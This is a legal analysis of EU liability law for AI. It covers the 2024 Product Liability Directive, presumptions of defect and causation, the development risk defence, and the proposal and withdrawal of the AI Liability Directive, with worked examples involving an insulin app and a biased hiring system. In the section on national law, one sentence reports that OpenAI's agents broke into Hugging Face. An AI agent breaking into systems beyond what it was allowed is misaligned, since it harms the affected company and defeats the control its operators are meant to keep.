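Article 10(4) of the European Union's 2024 directive drops the separate requirement to show that the product contributed to the damage. This matters more to someone like Mr W than to the patient, whose dose history shows what the app recommended. But if the court presumes only the defect, the claimant still needs to prove that the defect caused the damage, or rely on the presumption that applies when the damage is typical of such a defect.

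The final law also drops the sentence that allowed the defendant to contest the existence of "excessive difficulties", but under recital 48 defendants should still be able to contest them. The same recital contains a change that is more useful to the patient: she has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works.

Article 10(4) also protects the developer, because the presumption applies only if the claimant's difficulties remain "despite the disclosure of evidence". A claimant who never asked for the logs will struggle to convince a court that the case was too complex to prove.

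The developer can still rebut any presumption. It might use its logs to show that the patient typed 90 grams of carbohydrate instead of 30, and that 12 units was the correct dose for 90 grams. The patient could answer that people often mistype numbers and that a safe app would have flagged such an unusual amount for breakfast. Proving that the update was carefully tested would not help the developer.

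### Reversing the burden

Reversing the burden of proof, as consumer organisations had asked, would have spared the patient most of this, since the developer would have had to disprove both the defect and the causal link. The European Commission considered the reversal and abolishing the development risk defence as a single option, because both supporters and opponents saw the two measures as connected.

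BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed the Court's judgments but thought they did too little for people with complex claims and left protection uneven across the EU. The employers' federation BusinessEurope argued that national courts already had the tools to ease the burden where necessary. EFPIA, which represents the pharmaceutical industry, complained that some courts had eased it too much. Industry groups also pointed out that there was no empirical evidence that new technologies would make proof harder.

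BusinessEurope's argument is weaker than it looks, because courts with the same tools may use them differently. The French courts reached opposite results on the same facts in Mr W's case, which suggests that the system is unpredictable. This supports common rules, but not necessarily a full reversal of the burden of proof. Under a full reversal, a medicine's manufacturer would have to disprove a link with any illness that a patient developed after taking it, which may be impossible when the cause of the disease is unknown, as with multiple sclerosis. Article 9(4) at least required some evidence against the product before the manufacturer had to answer.

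The Commission's compromise was therefore defensible. The legislators kept its structure and changed the details mostly in favour of claimants. Industry gained access to claimants' evidence and the condition that disclosure comes first, but these concessions are smaller than the easier test claimants gained for complex cases.

### The development risk defence

Article 10(1)(e) of the proposal kept the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. The test is objective. Recital 52 of the 2024 directive refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer cannot use the defence because it did not know about a published study.

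BEUC has long argued that producers are better placed than consumers to reduce and insure against product risks, even undiscoverable ones. Industry replies that the development risk defence encourages innovation. The defence was the reason for only 4% of rejected claims, though this figure excludes people who never sued because they expected to lose on this ground. The 2018 evaluation concluded that the defence helped keep insurance costs stable, but found that countries without it had about as many cases. On this evidence, BEUC probably overestimated how much abolishing the defence would help claimants, and manufacturers probably overestimated how much it would harm industry.

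The defence has also become harder to use for software. In point 4.9 the EESC says the defence seems rather complex to argue in cases involving digital technology, which is probably right. The relevant period now includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and under the 2024 directive a manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw in the insulin app's method a year after release, while the developer is still updating the app, the developer can hardly argue that the flaw was undiscoverable.

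The Committee did not mention that the proposal would have extended the development risk defence to more countries. The 1985 directive let member states exclude it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely, Spain for medicines and food, Hungary for medicines, and France for products of the human body, such as blood. The proposal did not include this option or allow national rules to diverge, so these countries would have had to introduce the defence where they had excluded it.

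Article 18 of the 2024 directive restores the choice. Member states can keep their existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, provided that these serve a public interest and are proportionate. Before introducing one, a government must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion (recital 59).

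## The companion AI Liability Directive, from the Committee's support to withdrawal

Under the 2024 directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. AI can also cause other kinds of harm, such as by wrongly rejecting people for jobs or loans. In point 1.5 of its opinion, the Committee backed the Commission's plan for two laws, one with no-fault liability for defective products and the other, the AI Liability Directive, with fault-based liability for AI.

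Under recital 24 of the 2024 directive, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves make anyone liable. Suppose a logistics company uses an AI system that scores applications for a planning job and rejects any below 60 points before anybody reads them. A woman with ten years' experience scores 41 because she spent four years at home with her children, and the developer had trained the system mostly on the careers of men who took no such break. She has lost the chance of a salary but has no injury or damaged property, so she cannot use the directive against the developer.

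### How the directive would have worked

The AI Liability Directive would only have helped her prove a claim she already had under national law or another EU law. It would not have given her a new right to compensation either.

The first difficulty is evidence. Under Article 3 of the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the applicant would have had to ask the developer or the employer for the relevant records. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, even before suing anyone, as long as she had enough facts to make a claim plausible. This would have applied only to high-risk systems, because the EU's AI Act already requires companies to keep records on them. The Act's high-risk category includes recruitment tools. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

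The second difficulty is causation. The training records might show that the developer had used poor data, in breach of the AI Act. But the applicant would still struggle to prove that better data would have raised her score, since perhaps nobody can reconstruct how the system arrived at 41. Article 4 required the court to presume this link if she proved the breach and that the score caused her loss, and if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the score. The breached duty also had to be directly intended to prevent that kind of damage.

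For developers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted, such as poor training data or a design that made human oversight ineffective. An employer could be at fault for ignoring the instructions or entering irrelevant data. Failing to register the system with an authority would not have counted, because it could hardly have changed the score. Defendants could rebut the presumption, or prevent it from applying by showing that the claimant had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

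The applicant might still have lost her case. The presumption covered only the link between the breach and the score, so she would still have had to prove that the score lost her the job. With 300 people applying for one post, the developer could argue that the company would not have hired her anyway. Whether she could be compensated for losing the chance of the job would have depended on national law.

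She would have needed the directive less for a claim against the employer. Under EU equal treatment law, once a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. She has no comparable help against a software developer she has never dealt with.

### The Committee's second opinion

The Committee adopted a separate opinion on this proposal on the same day as its product liability opinion, by 154 votes to 1 with no abstentions. The rapporteur-general was Wautier Robyns de Schneidauer. Both opinions appear in the same issue of the Official Journal, this one at OJ C 140, p. 28. In the Polish edition, *Wniosek dotyczący dyrektywy Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady w sprawie dostosowania przepisów* (2023), the Committee gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a harm that would become easier to get compensation for, though it warns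 that some legal obstacles would remain. It also mentions people wrongly denied care or education by an AI system and people wrongly profiled by the police.

In point 2.2, the Committee asks for a legal definition of a decision made by AI. The only reason it gives is that this would remove legal uncertainty, but there is a much better one in recital 15 of the proposal, which excluded damage caused by a human decision if the AI system had only supplied information or advice. The directive would have covered a system that automatically rejected a job applicant. If the system instead sent the applicant's score to a recruiter, who glanced at it and clicked "reject", the employer and the developer could both have argued that a human had made the decision.

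The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove than usual when a human makes the decision. This is doubtful if the human mostly follows the AI system's score. The AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, so it would have been odd for the directive to stop applying in many of the cases where someone oversaw them. A definition could have settled how much thought a recruiter has to give an application before the decision counts as human.

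The Committee preferred what it called a moderate presumption to strict liability, under which whoever operates an AI system pays for the damage it causes, even without carelessness or a defect. It argued in point 7.6 that the presumption would help AI development in the EU and might encourage other countries to copy the rules, but gave no evidence for either claim. In the Commission's consultation, which drew 233 responses, members of the public, consumer organisations and academic institutions had strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses had thought strict liability disproportionate.

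The Committee also described the presumptions as more generous than they were. According to point 5.4, injured people would be able to rely on a presumption that operators had broken EU or national requirements. But the court would have presumed a breach only if the defendant disobeyed an order about evidence. Otherwise, the claimant would have had to prove it.

### Divergent rulings, disputes out of court and insurance

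The proposal set a minimum level of protection and let member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants. In *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, a summary in English, the EESC accepted this minimum harmonisation but was "wary of the risk of divergent interpretations" by businesses and judges. It called for clear definitions and better training, but these would have helped only a little because the Commission had deliberately left the meaning of fault, the types of damage and the standard of proof to national law. Two well-trained judges in different countries could still have reached opposite results in the applicant's case if only one of their countries compensated purely financial losses.

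The Committee's most practical request was for free and mandatory out-of-court dispute resolution in AI cases. National bodies would handle the disputes and the EU would coordinate them, as it does for financial services through the FIN-NET network. This would suit someone who has lost a few thousand euros and would otherwise spend more than that on an expert witness. The bodies would also record settlements, producing the kind of statistics for AI that the Committee found lacking in product liability. But the Committee did not explain whether "mandatory" meant that companies had to take part or that claimants had to try this route before going to court, which would delay strong claims.

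The Committee accepted the Commission's decision not to make insurance compulsory yet. Insurers had too few past claims to calculate premiums, and a single error in an AI system can cause many losses at once. For example, a faulty hiring tool may reject thousands of people in the same week. The Committee therefore asked the Commission to monitor the availability of insurance and collect incident reports, so it could later judge whether compulsory insurance or strict liability was necessary.

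The EESC wanted a review three years after the directive entered into force, saying that the proposed five years was too late. Article 5 of the proposal counted the five years from the end of the two-year transposition period, so the review would have come about seven years after entry into force. This strengthens the EESC's complaint. Three years was probably too soon, however, because the rules covered only damage that occurred after transposition. Reviewers would have had about a year of cases, few of which would have reached judgment.

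### One law or two

The Committee assumed that AI needed two liability laws. The German law professor Philipp Hacker argued in 2022 that the contrast between the no-fault and fault-based proposals was fictional, and that a single regulation should replace both. Regulations apply in every member state without transposition.

The proposed AI Liability Directive overlapped with the revised Product Liability Directive. To decide whether software is defective, a court has to ask how safe it should have been, and the answer often depends, as in a fault-based claim, on what a competent developer would have done. Both proposals also relied on disclosure and rebuttable presumptions, and a breach of the AI Act could be decisive under either.

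But "fictional" goes too far, because careful testing does not excuse the manufacturer of an unsafe product, whereas Article 4(2) of the AI Liability Directive would have required courts to consider the steps a developer had taken to manage risks. Proposing two laws also had a practical advantage, since one could be adopted without the other. If the Commission had proposed a single regulation, the disagreement over fault-based claims might have held up the rules on defective software as well.

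The legislators suspended work on the proposal until they finished the AI Act, according to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*. On 19 September 2024 Parliament's research service (EPRS) published Hacker's study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*. Hacker criticised the Commission for not exploring all the policy options and for abridging its analysis of costs and benefits, particularly those of strict liability. He recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI and other software, and turning the directive into a regulation on software liability.

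This criticism applies to the Committee too, because it had chosen the presumption over strict liability without a proper comparison of the two.

### How the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's reason, "No foreseeable agreement", and its promise to assess whether to put forward another proposal or choose a different approach.

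This was a prediction, since negotiations had hardly begun. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes only preliminary discussions in the Council, and Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing them. But Parliament was divided too. On 20 May its Internal Market Committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

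Bertolini (2025) compared four options in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study published in July for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which was responsible for the proposal. He rejected withdrawal because member states would then write their own rules, and companies would have to comply with all of them. He thought adopting the proposal unchanged would be even worse, because it would produce much the same fragmentation and make a better law harder to pass later. He considered a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems an improvement, but he preferred strict liability for them.

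Under Bertolini's model, the claimant would sue a single operator, the business that controls the system and profits from it. That operator could insure itself, include the cost in its prices and recover money from others in the supply chain. The rejected applicant would not have to examine anyone's training data. She would still have to show that the system had caused a loss that the law compensates, so even strict liability would not solve the problem of the 299 other applicants.

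The study came too late to affect the decision. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but on 3 December an overwhelming majority of its Legal Affairs Committee declined to do so. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributes the result to opposition from the centre-right and to progressive members' fear of harming their case in another lawsuit.

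### The dispute over the withdrawal

Supporters of the withdrawal argue that the EU should first see how its other new laws work. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted the Internal Market Committee's opinion, wanted to see the full effect of the 2024 Product Liability Directive before adding more rules, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. This argument is reasonable for defective AI products, since courts have not yet applied the directive, but much weaker for discrimination, which the directive does not cover.

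Others rely on the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said the Act is sufficient to address the risks of autonomous AI agents. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, answers that its fines can punish a company without compensating the person it harmed. Benifei is right, and the Commission made the same point in recital 2 of its 2022 proposal.

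Virkkunen also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Minimum harmonisation allows national rules to differ, as the Committee had warned, but withdrawing the directive does not remove those differences. Bertolini's version of the argument is stronger because he wanted to replace the weak law with a better one.

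The dispute resumed in Parliament on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed reluctance in the Council and pointed to the AI Act and the revised product liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, replied that when a phone charger explodes, the manufacturer is liable, and asked why AI companies should be treated differently. Her comparison is a poor argument for another law, because the 2024 directive already treats dangerous AI products much like dangerous chargers. She had a stronger case for rules on testing and development, a request that Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, because a developer may cause harm with a system it has not yet placed on the market.

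The Committee had already asked for new legislation by then. The EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), an opinion adopted on 21 January by 212 votes to none with 8 abstentions, calls for a "revised, comprehensive EU liability framework for AI" that closes the remaining gaps, and for any new initiative to rest on evidence and avoid "fragmented new obligations". The Committee does not say in the opinion whether it still prefers a presumption to strict liability, which is the main choice in designing such a framework. The Commission had not proposed such a framework by early December 2026.

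### What is left to national law

The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that fault-based claims for damage caused by AI now generally fall under national tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs outside a contract. These include most claims for purely financial loss, such as a business owner's claim after an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan, and claims against professionals who use AI carelessly. If a hospital harms a patient by ignoring the instructions for a sound diagnostic system, the 2024 directive does not help the patient, because the product is not defective.

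Only natural persons can claim under the 2024 directive, so companies also have to rely on national law or their contracts. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover its losses. The AI Liability Directive would have allowed companies to claim, but Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI had breached a duty of care.

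Other EU law covers some of what the 2024 directive leaves out. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for unlawful use of their personal data, and the rejected applicant can still rely on equal treatment law against the employer. To claim against the developer, she first has to find a national rule that covers her loss. In Germany, for example, the general rule on negligence does not normally cover purely financial loss. If she finds a rule, she has to prove the breach and its effect on her score without the disclosure rules and the presumption that the Committee had supported.
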